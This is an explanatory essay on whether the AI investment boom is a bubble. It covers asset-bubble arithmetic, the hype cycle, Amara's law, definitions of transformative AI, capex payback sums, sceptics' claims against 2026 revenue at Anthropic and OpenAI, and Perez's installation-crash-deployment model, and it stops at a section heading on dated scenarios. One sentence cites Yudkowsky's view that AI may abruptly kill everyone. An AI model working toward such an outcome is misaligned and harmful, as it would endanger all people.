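# Will AI follow a cycle of hype, bust and delayed impact? Timelines for transformative effects and the bubble question

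## Bubbles, hype cycles and transformative AI: what the terms mean

The AI boom is the surge of investment in artificial intelligence that followed OpenAI's release of the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, cite a Goldman Sachs estimate of about $765 billion in AI-related capital expenditure (capex) in 2026 alone. Capex is spending on long-lived assets, here mostly data centres, chips and power supply. Forecasters disagree about whether investors are overpaying, and about whether and when AI will change the world economy as much as the industrial revolution did. In one common forecast, hype is followed by a financial bust and then by enormous effects that arrive late, often in the 2030s.

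A fair amount of the disagreement about AI's future is about vocabulary. People use "bubble" and "hype" interchangeably, and "transformative" can mean anything from better office software to machines replacing all human labour.

### Asset bubbles

An asset bubble is a period in which prices are well above what the assets' expected future earnings justify. Investors discount future earnings because money that arrives later is worth less than money today. For example, an investor who requires a return of 8 per cent a year will pay $100 now for $108 next year.

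Suppose a company is forecast to pay its shareholders $10 a share next year, with the payment growing by 3 per cent a year forever. If investors require an 8 per cent return, each share is worth next year's payment divided by the gap between the required return and the growth rate: $10 ÷ (0.08 − 0.03) = $200. If the shares trade at $400, the forecast justifies only half the price. Wang and Chen write this split as P = F + B, where P is the price, F is the fundamental value and B is the bubble component. In this example, F and B are both $200.

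A buyer can justify a price of $400 in two ways. She can expect growth of 5.5 per cent instead of 3, since $10 ÷ 0.025 = $400. Or she can keep the 3 per cent growth estimate and accept a return of only 5.5 per cent because she thinks the company is safe, which also gives $400. After the dot-com crash, Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the US Federal Reserve, argued in *Economic volatility* (2002) that bubbles emerge when investors get one of these assumptions wrong, either by overestimating the sustainable rise in profits or by applying an unrealistically low discount rate.

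Greenspan's speech applies the same calculation to a real market. Between 1995 and 2000 the price of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, rose from 15 times earnings to nearly 30. Companies were paying out roughly 60 per cent of earnings, so the cash yield on a share fell from 4 per cent of its price to 2 per cent. For growth alone to make up the difference, real earnings would have had to grow 2 percentage points a year faster forever. He did not believe they would, although he did believe that productivity growth had picked up. He had warned Congress in 1999 that shares could be overpriced even when such an improvement was real.

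A bubble is hard to identify in advance because nobody can observe growth "for ever". In the example, 2.5 points of growth double the company's value, and honest analysts can easily differ by that much about a young industry. Greenspan said the Federal Reserve could not definitively identify the 1990s bubble "until after the fact". Wang and Chen add a more general problem, taken from the economist Eugene Fama: any test of whether a price is wrong also tests the analyst's model of the right price, so a share that looks overpriced may only mean that the model left something out. Even a crash doesn't quite prove there was a bubble, since bad news can bring down a price that was reasonable the day before. Earnings over the following years are a better check. Economists have applied indirect tests to AI shares, but these can only suggest that a bubble is more or less likely.

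Buyers in a bubble can be rational. Someone who knows that a $400 share is worth only $200 can still profit by selling to the next buyer, provided the bubble keeps growing. In the simplest model that Wang and Chen describe, the bubble component must earn the required return, here 8%, so $200 has to become $216 within a year on average. If there is a one-in-ten chance that the component falls to zero in that year, it has to reach $240 if it survives (0.9 × $240 = $216). Such a bubble would therefore produce steep price rises, but so would a run of good news about earnings.

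### The hype cycle and Amara's law

The hype cycle is a claim about expectations: they overshoot for a new technology, collapse, and recover as the technology finds real uses. Jackie Fenn, an analyst at the technology research firm Gartner, popularised the phrase in a report of January 1995, building on a "hype curve" that Word Spy's *hype cycle* entry credits to Howard Fosdick. Gartner divides the cycle into five phases:

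1. Innovation trigger. A breakthrough attracts publicity, often before anyone has a usable product.
2. Peak of inflated expectations. Some success stories appear, frequently alongside scores of failures.
3. Trough of disillusionment. Experiments fall short, interest wanes and some suppliers go under.
4. Slope of enlightenment. The benefits become clearer, better versions of the product arrive, and more companies pay for pilots.
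5. Plateau of productivity. Mainstream adoption takes off.

The chart plots expectations against time, according to The Irish Times' *Charting innovations’ path along the ‘Hype Cycle’*. It does not show prices. A technology that no listed company sells can pass through all five phases without any share being overpriced, and houses or tulips can have a bubble with no new technology involved. According to the article, Fenn saw technologies drop out of view and start to reappear after a year or two. Anyone who predicts an AI bust in the 2020s and a transformation in the late 2030s is assuming a much longer cycle than the one she observed. Whether real technologies follow the curve at all is disputed.

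Amara's law is that people expect too much of a new technology in the short run and too little in the long run. It comes from Roy Amara, president of the Institute for the Future, a forecasting think tank. Futility Closet's *Amara's Law* (2026) dates the remark to 1978, but the journalist Ridley writes in *We overestimate the impact of innovation in the short term but…* that the date is unclear and that colleagues place it in the 1960s or 1970s. The computing pioneer J.C.R. Licklider published a similar maxim in 1965, that people expect too much of one year and too little of five or ten.

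*Amara's Law* (2026), a column on the economics blog Digitopoly, explains why people overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run. It attributes the early error to friction, because a product that works in the laboratory still has to get through procurement, training, compatibility checks and the habits of its users. VideaHealth, which sells software for finding cavities in X-rays, won over dentists only after it learned that they liked coloured overlays, because patients who could see the cavity were more willing to have it filled. The column attributes the late error to the accumulation of many experiments. Hundreds of thousands of firms and users experimented with the internet after 1995, and nobody could have designed or foreseen everything they built.

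Amara's law gives no dates or magnitudes, and it doesn't imply that a crash will or won't happen. It would hold if AI in 2045 turned out somewhat more useful than people in 2030 had come to expect, even if the effects were quite modest.

### Transformative AI

The usual definition comes from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. He conceded that this leaves a lot to judgement, and added a more detailed version that AI could satisfy by any of three routes:

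- It could do all the work of human scientists, unaided, in developing some technology that then causes such a transition.
- It could perform, at roughly human cost, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or more than half of the world's wages.
- It could drive the transition directly, for example through surveillance or autonomous weapons.

*The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) objects that it remains far from obvious what "comparable to the industrial revolution" would mean. The objection is fair, but the phrase does indicate a rough scale. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, Muehlhauser charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history. The change after the industrial revolution was much larger than any around the Black Death or the two world wars, and much larger than what people usually mean by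 a "fourth industrial revolution".

Economists tend to prefer a growth threshold. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) defines "explosive growth" as an annual rise of more than 30 per cent in gross world product, the combined output of all countries. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) requires world output to exceed 130 per cent of its highest level in any earlier year, so that a rebound from a disaster does not count. Such growth would be about ten times the usual rate in advanced economies. The table shows how an economy that starts at 100 would grow at different rates.

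| Annual growth | After 5 years | After 10 years | Time to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 110 | 122 | 35 years |
| 10% | 161 | 259 | 7.3 years |
| 30% | 371 | 1,379 | 2.6 years |

Published forecasts for AI span almost this whole range. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add less than 2 per cent to US output over ten years (Potlogea and Ho, 2025, *AI and explosive growth redux*), which would raise the 122 in the first row to 124 at most. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that widespread adoption could add 7 per cent to annual world output over a decade, which would raise the 122 to about 130. It also cites Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks growth of 30 per cent a year or more is possible by the end of this decade.

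The 10 per cent row is hard to classify. Growth at that rate is well below the explosive threshold, but it would end the 150 years of steady growth per head that Davidson finds in the leading economies, and many people would call such a several-fold acceleration transformative. The two definitions also classify the industrial revolution differently. It sped growth up roughly tenfold, on Erdil and Besiroglu's comparison, but from a very low base and over generations, so it would fail a test of 30 per cent a year. Growth figures can also miss a transformation altogether. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom *The economic alignment problem* also quotes, expects growth to stay near 5 per cent a year until AI abruptly kills everyone.

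Artificial general intelligence (AGI) differs from transformative AI, although many forecasts treat them as the same. In the common definition that Karnofsky quotes, AGI is a machine that could perform any intellectual task a human can. That definition concerns what a system can do, whereas transformative AI, as LessWrong's *Transformative AI* entry points out, refers to effects on the world. Writers disagree about which is harder to reach. Karnofsky considered transformative AI the looser term, since a system that excelled only at scientific research might transform the world while lacking many human abilities. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) sets a somewhat higher bar for transformative AI than for AGI, because it also requires wide economic use. Either could come first. An AGI that costs too much to run, or that regulators keep out of hospitals and banks, would leave the economy much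 as it was.

A forecast of "transformative AI by 2035" can be about what AI systems will be able to do by then or about how much the economy will have changed. Karnofsky's detailed definition is largely about capabilities, so an AI could meet it on the day its developers finish testing, years before most workplaces change. Muehlhauser notes that Open Philanthropy meant the time by which an enormous impact would be more or less locked in, and that the impact itself might come later.

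### Four curves under one name

Talk of "the AI boom" runs together at least four things that belong on separate charts:

- expectations and prices, meaning what people believe about AI and what they pay for AI assets;
- investment, the money going into data centres, chips and training compute (the amount of calculation used to build a model);
- capability, what AI systems can do in tests or in use;
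- economic impact, the change in output, productivity and wages.

They are connected, because high share prices let companies raise capital cheaply to buy computing power, which is a main driver of capability. Capability turns into economic impact only through diffusion, the spread of a technology through firms and households together with the changes in work that make it profitable. But any of these steps can be slow or fail.

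In his account of the dot-com years, Greenspan records that share prices peaked in March 2000, while high-tech manufacturing capacity rose by more than 40 per cent over that year. Demand for a number of high-tech products was doubling or tripling annually, but in many cases supply was growing even faster, so returns collapsed, and then investment did too. On this precedent, rapid growth in the use of AI would not show that the investment will be profitable.

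In digital music, MP3 compression worked, and the file-sharing service Napster proved that people wanted it. The record industry's revenues still fell, amid lawsuits. According to Digitopoly, it took about two decades for licensing, payment systems and phones to come together as the streaming business. Anyone who looked only at revenue in those early years would have concluded that the technology had been oversold.

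### Two questions and four accounts

Once the curves are separated, the remaining questions are whether AI assets are overpriced and whether, and when, AI will be transformative. Any combination of answers is possible.

| | AI is not transformative | Transformative, but late | Transformative soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets overpriced | Investors paid for a revolution and got useful software | Investors were right about the size and wrong about the date | The economy changes fast, but rivals and customers take the gains |
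| Assets fairly priced | AI firms earn good profits from a moderate technology | Prices already allow for a long wait | Profits arrive about as quickly as buyers hope |

Shares can be overpriced even if AI rapidly transforms the economy. A share is a claim on one company's profits, and because of competition, most of the benefit can go to that company's customers or to firms that don't exist yet.

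Prices could equally be fair without any transformation. Suppose AI adds 2 per cent to a US economy of about $30 trillion, or $600 billion a year, and AI companies keep a third of that as profit. At the 8 per cent return and 3 per cent growth of the earlier example, those profits of $200 billion a year would be worth $4 trillion.

A mistake about timing alone can create a bubble. If the $200 company's payments all start ten years later than investors expect, and nothing else changes, the shares are worth about $93. The idea of a bust followed by a transformation rests on this arithmetic, since investors can lose more than half their money even if they are right about everything except the timing.

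All six worlds are possible, but not necessarily equally likely. Given the prices investors now pay, evidence of disappointing economic effects would make overpricing more likely. Overpricing may also vary across the industry. Wang and Chen judge that the largest listed suppliers of AI infrastructure have substantial earnings, while thinly profitable application firms and speculative data-centre projects look more like a bubble.

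Four accounts of the future compete over these questions:

- On the simple bubble account, AI assets are overpriced because the technology will not deliver the large effects that investors expect.
- On the delayed-impact account, investment overshoots and a bust follows, but AI goes on to transform the economy years later.
- On the fast-transformation account, the transformation arrives by the early 2030s without a long pause, whatever share prices do on the way.
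- On the ordinary-technology account, AI spreads as electricity or computers did, with moderate effects over several decades, and its assets may or may not be overpriced.

Some forecasters don't fit neatly into one of these accounts. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) points out that Acemoglu deliberately stopped his estimate at ten years and expressed scepticism about forecasting further. His small number is therefore as compatible with a transformation that begins in year eleven as it is with the ordinary-technology account.

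## The view that AI is a bubble with too little behind it

The best-known advocate of the simple bubble account is Ed Zitron, who runs a public relations firm and writes a long, furious newsletter about the finances of AI companies. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues a version of it, and the journalist Jeremy Hsu gathered much of the evidence in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down* in December 2025. The sceptics don't agree on everything, but between them they make an argument with four steps:

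1. The spending on data centres and chips can only pay off if AI brings in enormous revenue.
2. That revenue won't come, because most customers get little out of AI products.
3. Customers get little because the systems are too unreliable to replace much human labour.
4. Current methods of building AI won't fix this, so waiting won't help.

### The payback sum

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta are the four biggest spenders, and in mid-2026 their plans for the year came to roughly $725 billion. Equipment has to earn back its cost before it wears out or goes out of date, plus a return on whatever part of the cost is still outstanding. The level yearly payment that does both works like a mortgage payment:

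yearly charge = cost × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

Here r is the required return and n is the life of the equipment in years. With a 10 per cent return and a five-year life, the charge is 26.4 per cent of the cost, or about $191 billion a year. With a three-year life it is 40.2 per cent, or about $292 billion.

Sceptics favour the shorter lifespan. Mihir Kshirsagar of Princeton, cited in the Bulletin article, writes that AI chips usually lose their economic value within a few years, because newer chips overtake them and heavy use wears them out. But three years is too short for the whole investment, since buildings and power lines last much longer.

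Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, adds up the four companies' guidance after their third-quarter results and gets $720–740 billion. The table uses the midpoint, $730 billion, and assumes that half of what customers pay is left for the hardware after electricity, staff, sales and research. Spending by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, provides a rough check on that assumption. According to Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, the company spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, or 55 per cent of its $16.3 billion revenue. The cloud companies that received much of that money had their own power and staff costs, so the assumption of a half is probably a little generous to the industry.

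| $730bn of capex, 10% return | Five-year life | Three-year life |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly capital charge | $193bn | $294bn |
| Yearly revenue needed | $385bn | $587bn |
| Revenue needed if a quarter of the capex serves other business | $289bn | $440bn |

The last row is there because much of this money goes to things other than chatbots. Amazon's capital spending includes warehouses, Google and Meta use their chips to rank search results and advertisements, and many cloud customers rent ordinary servers. The companies don't publish the split, so the figure of a quarter is only an illustration.

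In the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic took in about $17 billion and OpenAI $10 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Together that makes $108 billion a year, or 28 per cent of the $385 billion. The growth in cloud sales is of a similar size. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) reports third-quarter sales of $46 billion at Amazon Web Services, up 39 per cent on the year, and $30.7 billion at Google Cloud, up 103 per cent. Their combined increase over the year is about $114 billion at an annual rate. The two totals can't be added, because Anthropic and OpenAI rent computing from the cloud companies, and some of the cloud companies' growth has nothing to do with AI.

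That covers only a single year's purchases. If the four companies spent $730 billion every year on equipment that lasted five years, they would be paying off five years' purchases at once and would need about $1.9 trillion of revenue a year. Published estimates are similar. The consultancy Bain, cited in the Bulletin article, estimated that $500 billion of data-centre building a year would require $2 trillion of annual revenue, and expected the industry to fall $800 billion short. The newsletter econjared, run by Jared Bernstein, formerly President Biden's chief economic adviser, compares several independent calculations. Its article *A Budding Consensus on AI Revenues* puts the need at $2.4–3.0 trillion of additional yearly revenue by 2030, five to six times what the companies make now.

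That ratio implies present AI revenue of between $400 billion and $600 billion, several times what Anthropic and OpenAI sell, so Bernstein and his co-author must be counting very broadly. Their broad count already covers the $385 billion in the table and puts the whole shortfall in the future, whereas a narrow count leaves the industry well short today. Either way, revenue has to multiply within a few years, so the first step of the argument is sound. The companies are also becoming less able to wait for that revenue. Hsu reported that Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle were spending 60 per cent of their operating cash flow on capex as of June 2025. In the first nine months of 2026, the same five spent $556.9 billion, or 103 per cent of their $542.9 billion cash flow, according to the Reuters figures in Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* (2026).

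### Why the revenue might not come

In late 2025, the evidence on AI's customers looked bad for the industry. Hsu cites US Census Bureau data showing that AI use had flattened or begun to fall at companies with more than 250 employees. The software company Atlassian found that 96 per cent of companies had seen no significant productivity gains. The Yale Budget Lab found no discernible disruption of the labour market 33 months after ChatGPT's release.

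Zitron attributes the buying that did take place to fashion. He says executives who don't understand their own companies' work bought AI because it impressed them and because they expected it to give them power over labour. If he is right, demand could vanish quickly, since executives who bought AI because their peers did would also stop when their peers stopped.

Revenue could also fall short even if the products are good. If cheap open models, which anyone can download and run, are only months behind the best ones, no company can charge much more than the cost of running a model. *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times, lists this among investors' worries about Anthropic.

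The third step, unreliability, matters because errors compound. A system that gets each step of a job right 95 per cent of the time will finish a twenty-step job without a mistake only 36 per cent of the time (0.95 to the power of 20). Someone has to check the output, and the checking can cancel the saving. Jim Covello, head of global equity research at Goldman Sachs, said in June 2024 that his team had found AI could update the historical data in its company models faster than a person could, but at six times the cost. He doubted that the technology would ever reason well enough to replace people at complex work, where much of a person's value lies in spotting unusual cases. A year later the research organisation METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers and 246 tasks. The programmers took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI tools, but afterwards believed the tools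 had made them 20 per cent faster. Across three company experiments with 4,867 developers, however, those with a coding assistant completed 26 per cent more tasks.

All of this evidence concerns models from early 2025 or before, so the argument depends on the fourth step. If the methods still have room to improve, the shortcomings of those models are weak evidence that AI is a bubble.

Marcus has argued for years that neural networks of the current kind generalise poorly to cases unlike their training data, and that more data and computing power will not fix this. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, quantified a related concern in October 2025, when much of the progress was coming from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and its developers reward success. Ord estimated that a jump as large as the one between successive GPT generations would take about a million times more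 computing power spent this way. The early increases added little to the total computing power used in training because reinforcement learning was a tiny share of it. Once reinforcement learning uses as much as the rest of training, a further tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5 (from 1 + 1 to 1 + 10), and each one after that by nearly ten.

In a 2025 survey of AI researchers, 76 per cent thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. That is compatible with a fair chance that it would, and with systems that fall short of AGI but are worth a great deal of money. Ord's calculation is also limited, because he estimates the cost of one route to better models and assumes that researchers won't find a cheaper one. Models kept improving through 2026, so if there is a limit to this progress, the industry had not reached it by then.

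### Who denies what

The sceptics disagree about the fourth step. Zitron more or less denies that AI will have large effects. *AI Bubble 2027* (Zitron, August 2025) predicts that the only enormous impact of language models over the next decade will be to show how little business leaders understand, and that the models will not bring innovation or returns to match. Covello's doubts about reasoning go nearly as far.

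Marcus denies only that today's methods lead to AGI, and wants researchers to combine neural networks with explicit symbolic reasoning. Some sceptics in the effective altruism movement, a philanthropic community that worries a lot about advanced AI, similarly think AGI will probably come one day but isn't close. Hsu discusses only what current technology can do, and calls the claims about replacing workers overblown "or at least premature".

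The two positions have much the same implications for someone who owns AI shares, because if the transformation needs an invention that nobody has made yet, the chips bought in 2026 will be scrap before it arrives. But they imply very different forecasts for the 2040s, since Marcus's position is compatible with a transformation that arrives late. Bernstein's co-author no longer holds the simple bubble view. He expects trillions of dollars in profits eventually, but later than the investment requires.

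Zitron sometimes makes this narrower argument too, about finance rather than technology. Blaze Media's *Top lab's financial data shows the AI bubble is about to pop* (October 2026) quoted him as saying that the industry's debt would be unsustainable even if one thought AI was "the most important thing ever".

### The disappointment of 2025

Events favoured the sceptics most between August and October 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August after more than two years of anticipation, and many users found it underwhelming. It included a router, which decides which model should answer each question. OpenAI presented the router as efficient, but Zitron reported that it was inefficient. Meta froze its AI hiring, and by October the Bank of England and the International Monetary Fund had both warned about an AI bubble. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Is there an AI Winter coming?* (2025) traces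 the change of mood to GPT-5 and to one statistic from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

NANDA, a project at the MIT Media Lab, reported that 95 per cent of organisations were getting "zero return" from generative AI. Its report drew on interviews and surveys with a few hundred people and a review of 300 public AI projects. The narrower finding behind the headline figure was that about 5 per cent of pilot programmes led to rapid revenue growth, while the great majority had little or no measurable effect on profit and loss.

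A pilot could therefore save staff a lot of time and still count as a failure if the saving didn't show up in the accounts. Critics also objected that the sample was small and hardly random, and that many pilots were too recent to have paid off. The 5 per cent figure covered tools built for particular tasks, while the report found much wider use of ordinary chatbots. NANDA also develops technology for networks of AI agents, so it had some interest in finding that existing tools didn't work.

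The NANDA report's headline number therefore deserves little weight, but the Boston Consulting Group surveyed more than 1,250 firms that autumn and also found that only 5 per cent had real returns, while 60 per cent had little or no benefit. Most companies probably weren't making money from AI in 2025, and the sceptics inferred that they would soon stop paying for it.

### What happened to revenue in 2026

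The table shows revenue and operating losses at Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies that sell little besides AI. Anthropic's annual figures come from Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026). The third-quarter losses and OpenAI's second-quarter loss come from PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026).

| | Revenue | Operating loss | Loss per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
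| Anthropic, 2024 | $0.39bn | $2.98bn | $7.72 |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.59bn | $8.06bn | $1.76 |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $16.3bn | $0.69bn | $0.04 |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0bn | $0.57bn | $0.03 |
| OpenAI, second quarter of 2026 | about $6.7bn | $10.1bn | $1.50 |
| OpenAI, third quarter of 2026 | $10.0bn | $10.9bn | $1.09 |

To his credit, Zitron made predictions in August 2025 that were specific enough to check. He thought it would be "nigh-on impossible" for OpenAI or Anthropic to go public. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, a record for any stock market debut according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). He also expected any listing to expose rotten economics, and Anthropic's prospectus showed an operating loss of 4 cents per dollar of revenue.

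Zitron also argued that OpenAI's deal to pay the cloud company Oracle $30 billion a year by 2028 would make sense only if OpenAI earned more than $4 billion a month. This sounded fanciful, because OpenAI had just had its first $1 billion month. By October 2026 it was telling investors that its annualised revenue was $50 billion, or $4.2 billion a month. He had also said, correctly, that OpenAI would still need to raise a lot of money.

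Zitron relayed a venture capitalist's estimate that start-up funding would run out around February 2027. That date hasn't come yet, but Anthropic's listing and a private share sale alongside it raised about $107 billion in one week.

The claim that revenue would stall was wrong for 2026 by a wide margin. But revenue measures only what customers pay. Zitron's complaint is that customers don't earn back what they spend on AI, and Anthropic's accounts can't show whether that is true.

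### The sceptics' replies

The simplest reply is that revenue isn't profit. Bernstein's newsletter reports that in 2025 Anthropic lost $1.76 and OpenAI $1.60 for every dollar of revenue, more than double Uber's rate in 2016 and more than five times Amazon's in 1999. The comparison was out of date for Anthropic within months. Some coverage leads with Anthropic's net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but $72.4 billion of that is an accounting effect, recorded because notes that investors can convert into Anthropic shares became more valuable as the company did. The objection applies better to OpenAI, which still loses more than it takes in.

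A stronger reply is that prices are too low to last. If investors cover half of OpenAI's costs, its customers are buying at a discount, and their demand at full price is unknown. OpenAI cut prices aggressively in 2026, and only about 8.5 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users pay. It would have had to charge about twice as much to cover its third-quarter costs from the same sales. But part of the loss pays for developing future models, so it doesn't show that OpenAI loses money on each answer it sells. Anthropic's revenue comfortably exceeds all its spending on computing, including training. Any subsidy of its prices would have to come from its suppliers, two of which, Amazon and Google, are also big shareholders.

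Since the listing, Zitron has focused on who the customers are. In Asianet Newsable's *Ed Zitron Calls Anthropic IPO ‘Exit Liquidity’* he cites data from Ramp, a corporate card company, suggesting that 1 per cent of customers supply 80 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue. He describes these customers as mostly unprofitable start-ups that depend on venture capital. If so, a sharp fall in venture funding would directly reduce both companies' revenue. But Ramp's data cover only the companies that use its services. Anthropic states in its prospectus that more than half of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, each paid it at least $100,000 over a year, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026). Revenue could still be heavily concentrated among the top customers, but Anthropic's customers are not all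 start-ups.

He also called the listing "exit liquidity", a chance for early investors to unload their shares on the public. However, Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026) reports that Anthropic itself issued about 956 million of the 980 million shares, so existing holders sold just over 2 per cent of the total that day. They may sell more later.

For years sceptics distrusted the revenue figures because the companies published run rates, which are the latest month's or quarter's revenue multiplied up to a year. Anthropic's run rates have held up. InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude* gives a run rate of $47 billion for late May 2026, and the revenue that Anthropic later reported for April to June works out at about $46 billion a year. The figures still depend on how a company counts revenue. When a customer buys Claude through Amazon's cloud, Anthropic could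 book the whole payment or only its own share, as Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* noted before the accounts came out. OpenAI and Anthropic have historically calculated revenue differently, so adding their figures together, as the payback comparison does, gives only a rough total.

OpenAI's figures are less reliable because they reach the public through leaks from investor meetings. Blake (2026), in *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B*, reports that the company's annualised figure fell from about $70 billion to $50 billion, partly because of an accounting change. The Paypers, however, relays a Reuters account in which the $70 billion was only OpenAI's projection for the end of 2026.

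The sceptics' best remaining evidence is about what happens if growth stops. Anthropic has committed to spending more than $500 billion over a decade, much of it payable whether or not it uses the capacity. One equipment lease costs about $125 billion over five years. But 80 per cent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 was usage-based, and many of its customers have made no long-term commitment. Its quarterly revenue growth slowed from more than 140 per cent in the second quarter to 47 per cent in the third. Even at that pace, the two companies' combined revenue would pass $385 billion a year within about four quarters.

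EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue at the end of November was the same as two months earlier, and that its quarterly performance was running nearly 20 per cent below plan. Two months without growth are weak evidence of a lasting slowdown, especially after price cuts, which reduce revenue first and increase usage later if they work. But the payback calculation allows only a few years for revenue to multiply, and a flat year at OpenAI would use up much of that time.

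## The view that a bust comes first and the large effects later

A flat year at OpenAI would fit the delayed-impact account as well as Zitron's, because both include a bust. The delayed-impact account adds a transformation afterwards, mostly in the 2030s. Jasper Jackson, managing editor of an AI newsletter, said in Transformer's *Nine AI predictions for 2026* (2026) that he hated to agree with Zitron but thought a crash "highly likely". He added that he wasn't calling AI itself a bubble.

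### From a real advance to a bust, and back

The account is a chain of causes:

1. AI systems become good enough that people pay for them.
2. Companies build data centres for the demand they expect several years ahead, since a company that waits for proof may lose the market to one that didn't.
3. Demand grows, but more slowly than the builders had planned.
4. Lenders and shareholders take fright. New funding dries up, and weaker companies fail or sell themselves cheaply.
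5. The survivors pick up data centres, software and trained staff for a fraction of what these cost to create, and can sell AI for less.
6. Over several years, other firms change how they work to take advantage of it.
7. Output and productivity rise enormously.

Debt can easily bankrupt a company even while demand is booming. For example, a data-centre company might owe its lenders $100 million a year and expect its revenue to triple from $60 million to $180 million. If revenue only doubles, to $120 million, and $40 million of that goes on power and staff, the remaining $80 million doesn't cover the debt payments and the company fails.

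Failures can then spread, because AI companies finance their own customers. In *Dot-Com lessons for the AI bubble*, the British politician Chi Onwurah (2026), who was an engineer at a telecoms equipment maker that failed, describes how suppliers in that industry helped customers pay for the suppliers' own products. When such a supplier runs short of money, it has to stop lending and loses the sale too. Onwurah sees the same pattern in AI, where Microsoft has invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI and also sells it cloud services.

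The fifth step depends on how buyers respond to lower prices. AI companies bill by the token, a small chunk of text. Huxiu's *AI泡沫破裂后的机会窗口* (2026), a Chinese essay on the aftermath of an AI crash, estimates that each 10 per cent cut in the token price raises usage by 12 to 18 per cent. Revenue then rises by 1 to 6 per cent (0.9 × 1.12 ≈ 1.01 and 0.9 × 1.18 ≈ 1.06). If the same ratio held for larger cuts, halving the price would multiply usage by two to three. But the estimate describes a boom, and customers in a recession might respond less.

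The outcome also depends on which companies survive. In the dot-com crash, the infrastructure builders Global Crossing and WorldCom went bankrupt, and Nortel and Lucent, which supplied the equipment, lost about 99 per cent of their stock value, while Microsoft, Google and Amazon bought up would-be rivals. In AI, those three companies are among the biggest builders. They would probably survive a crash, but they would have less reason than a bankrupt company's creditors to sell computing at very low prices. Step five will therefore happen only if many smaller, indebted builders fail or the giants compete fiercely.

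The bust may lengthen the delay. In *After the Bubble Bursts*, the economist Paul Krugman argues that the bursting of an AI bubble would almost surely cause a recession, probably a worse one than the recession that followed the 1990s tech boom. He expects unemployment to stay high for several years even if the recession is short. Firms that are short of cash tend to put off expensive reorganisations, and they have less reason to automate when workers are cheap and easy to find. Some firms would instead use AI to cut their wage bills, so the net effect is uncertain.

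### Perez's installation, crash and deployment

The economist Carlota Perez set out the best-known version of this sequence in *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002). She divides industrial history since the 1770s into five technological surges, each lasting about half a century. In each surge, an installation period led by financiers ends in a crash, and a deployment period led by ordinary producers follows. The right-hand column gives rough AI equivalents.

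| Stage | What happens in Perez's model | AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Installation: irruption | A new technology appears and draws in money that older industries can no longer use profitably | Neural networks begin to work well in the 2010s, and ChatGPT shows the public |
| Installation: frenzy | Share prices lose touch with earnings, and companies build infrastructure far ahead of demand | The data-centre boom from 2023 onwards |
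| Turning point | A crash and a recession, after which governments rewrite the rules | An AI bust, then new law on jobs, ownership and access to computing |
| Deployment: synergy | The technology spreads through the whole economy on infrastructure that already exists | Hospitals, banks and factories rebuild their work around cheap AI |
| Deployment: maturity | Markets fill up, and investors look for the next new thing | The 2040s or later |

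The Huxiu essay argues that only a frenzy gets infrastructure built, because no sober investor would pay for it decades before it earns a return. The essay places AI near the end of its frenzy, comparing about $175 billion of real annual revenue from generative AI with more than $450 billion of capital spending on AI by three cloud companies in 2026. After the crash, the data centres and the skills of millions of people who had learned to use AI would remain.

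The crash is useful too, because it breaks the political hold of those who profited from the boom. The Huxiu essay even argues that a soft landing would be bad, since a mild recession would leave vested interests in place and lead to a gilded age without growth. This is the weakest part of the argument, because a deep recession also takes away the tax revenue and political goodwill that governments need to build anything, and the rules that follow may be no better.

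Perez's dates don't fit an imminent AI bust very well. In her five surges, the crash came roughly 20 to 30 years after the surge began. If AI's surge began in 2012, when neural networks started their current run of success, the crash would come between about 2032 and 2042. A bust in 2027 would be early, and a transformation in the 2030s would be even further ahead of her pattern, in which the large effects follow the crash.

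AI may not count as a new surge. Perez dates the fifth surge, the age of information technology, from Intel's microprocessor in 1971 and places its crash in 2000. AI might be a late product of that surge. If so, the turning point is long past, AI belongs to the deployment period, and her model gives no reason to expect another frenzy and crash.

### Scenarios with dates

Several forecasters have written year-by-year predictions, but the full sequence of boom, bust and late transformation is hard to find in them.

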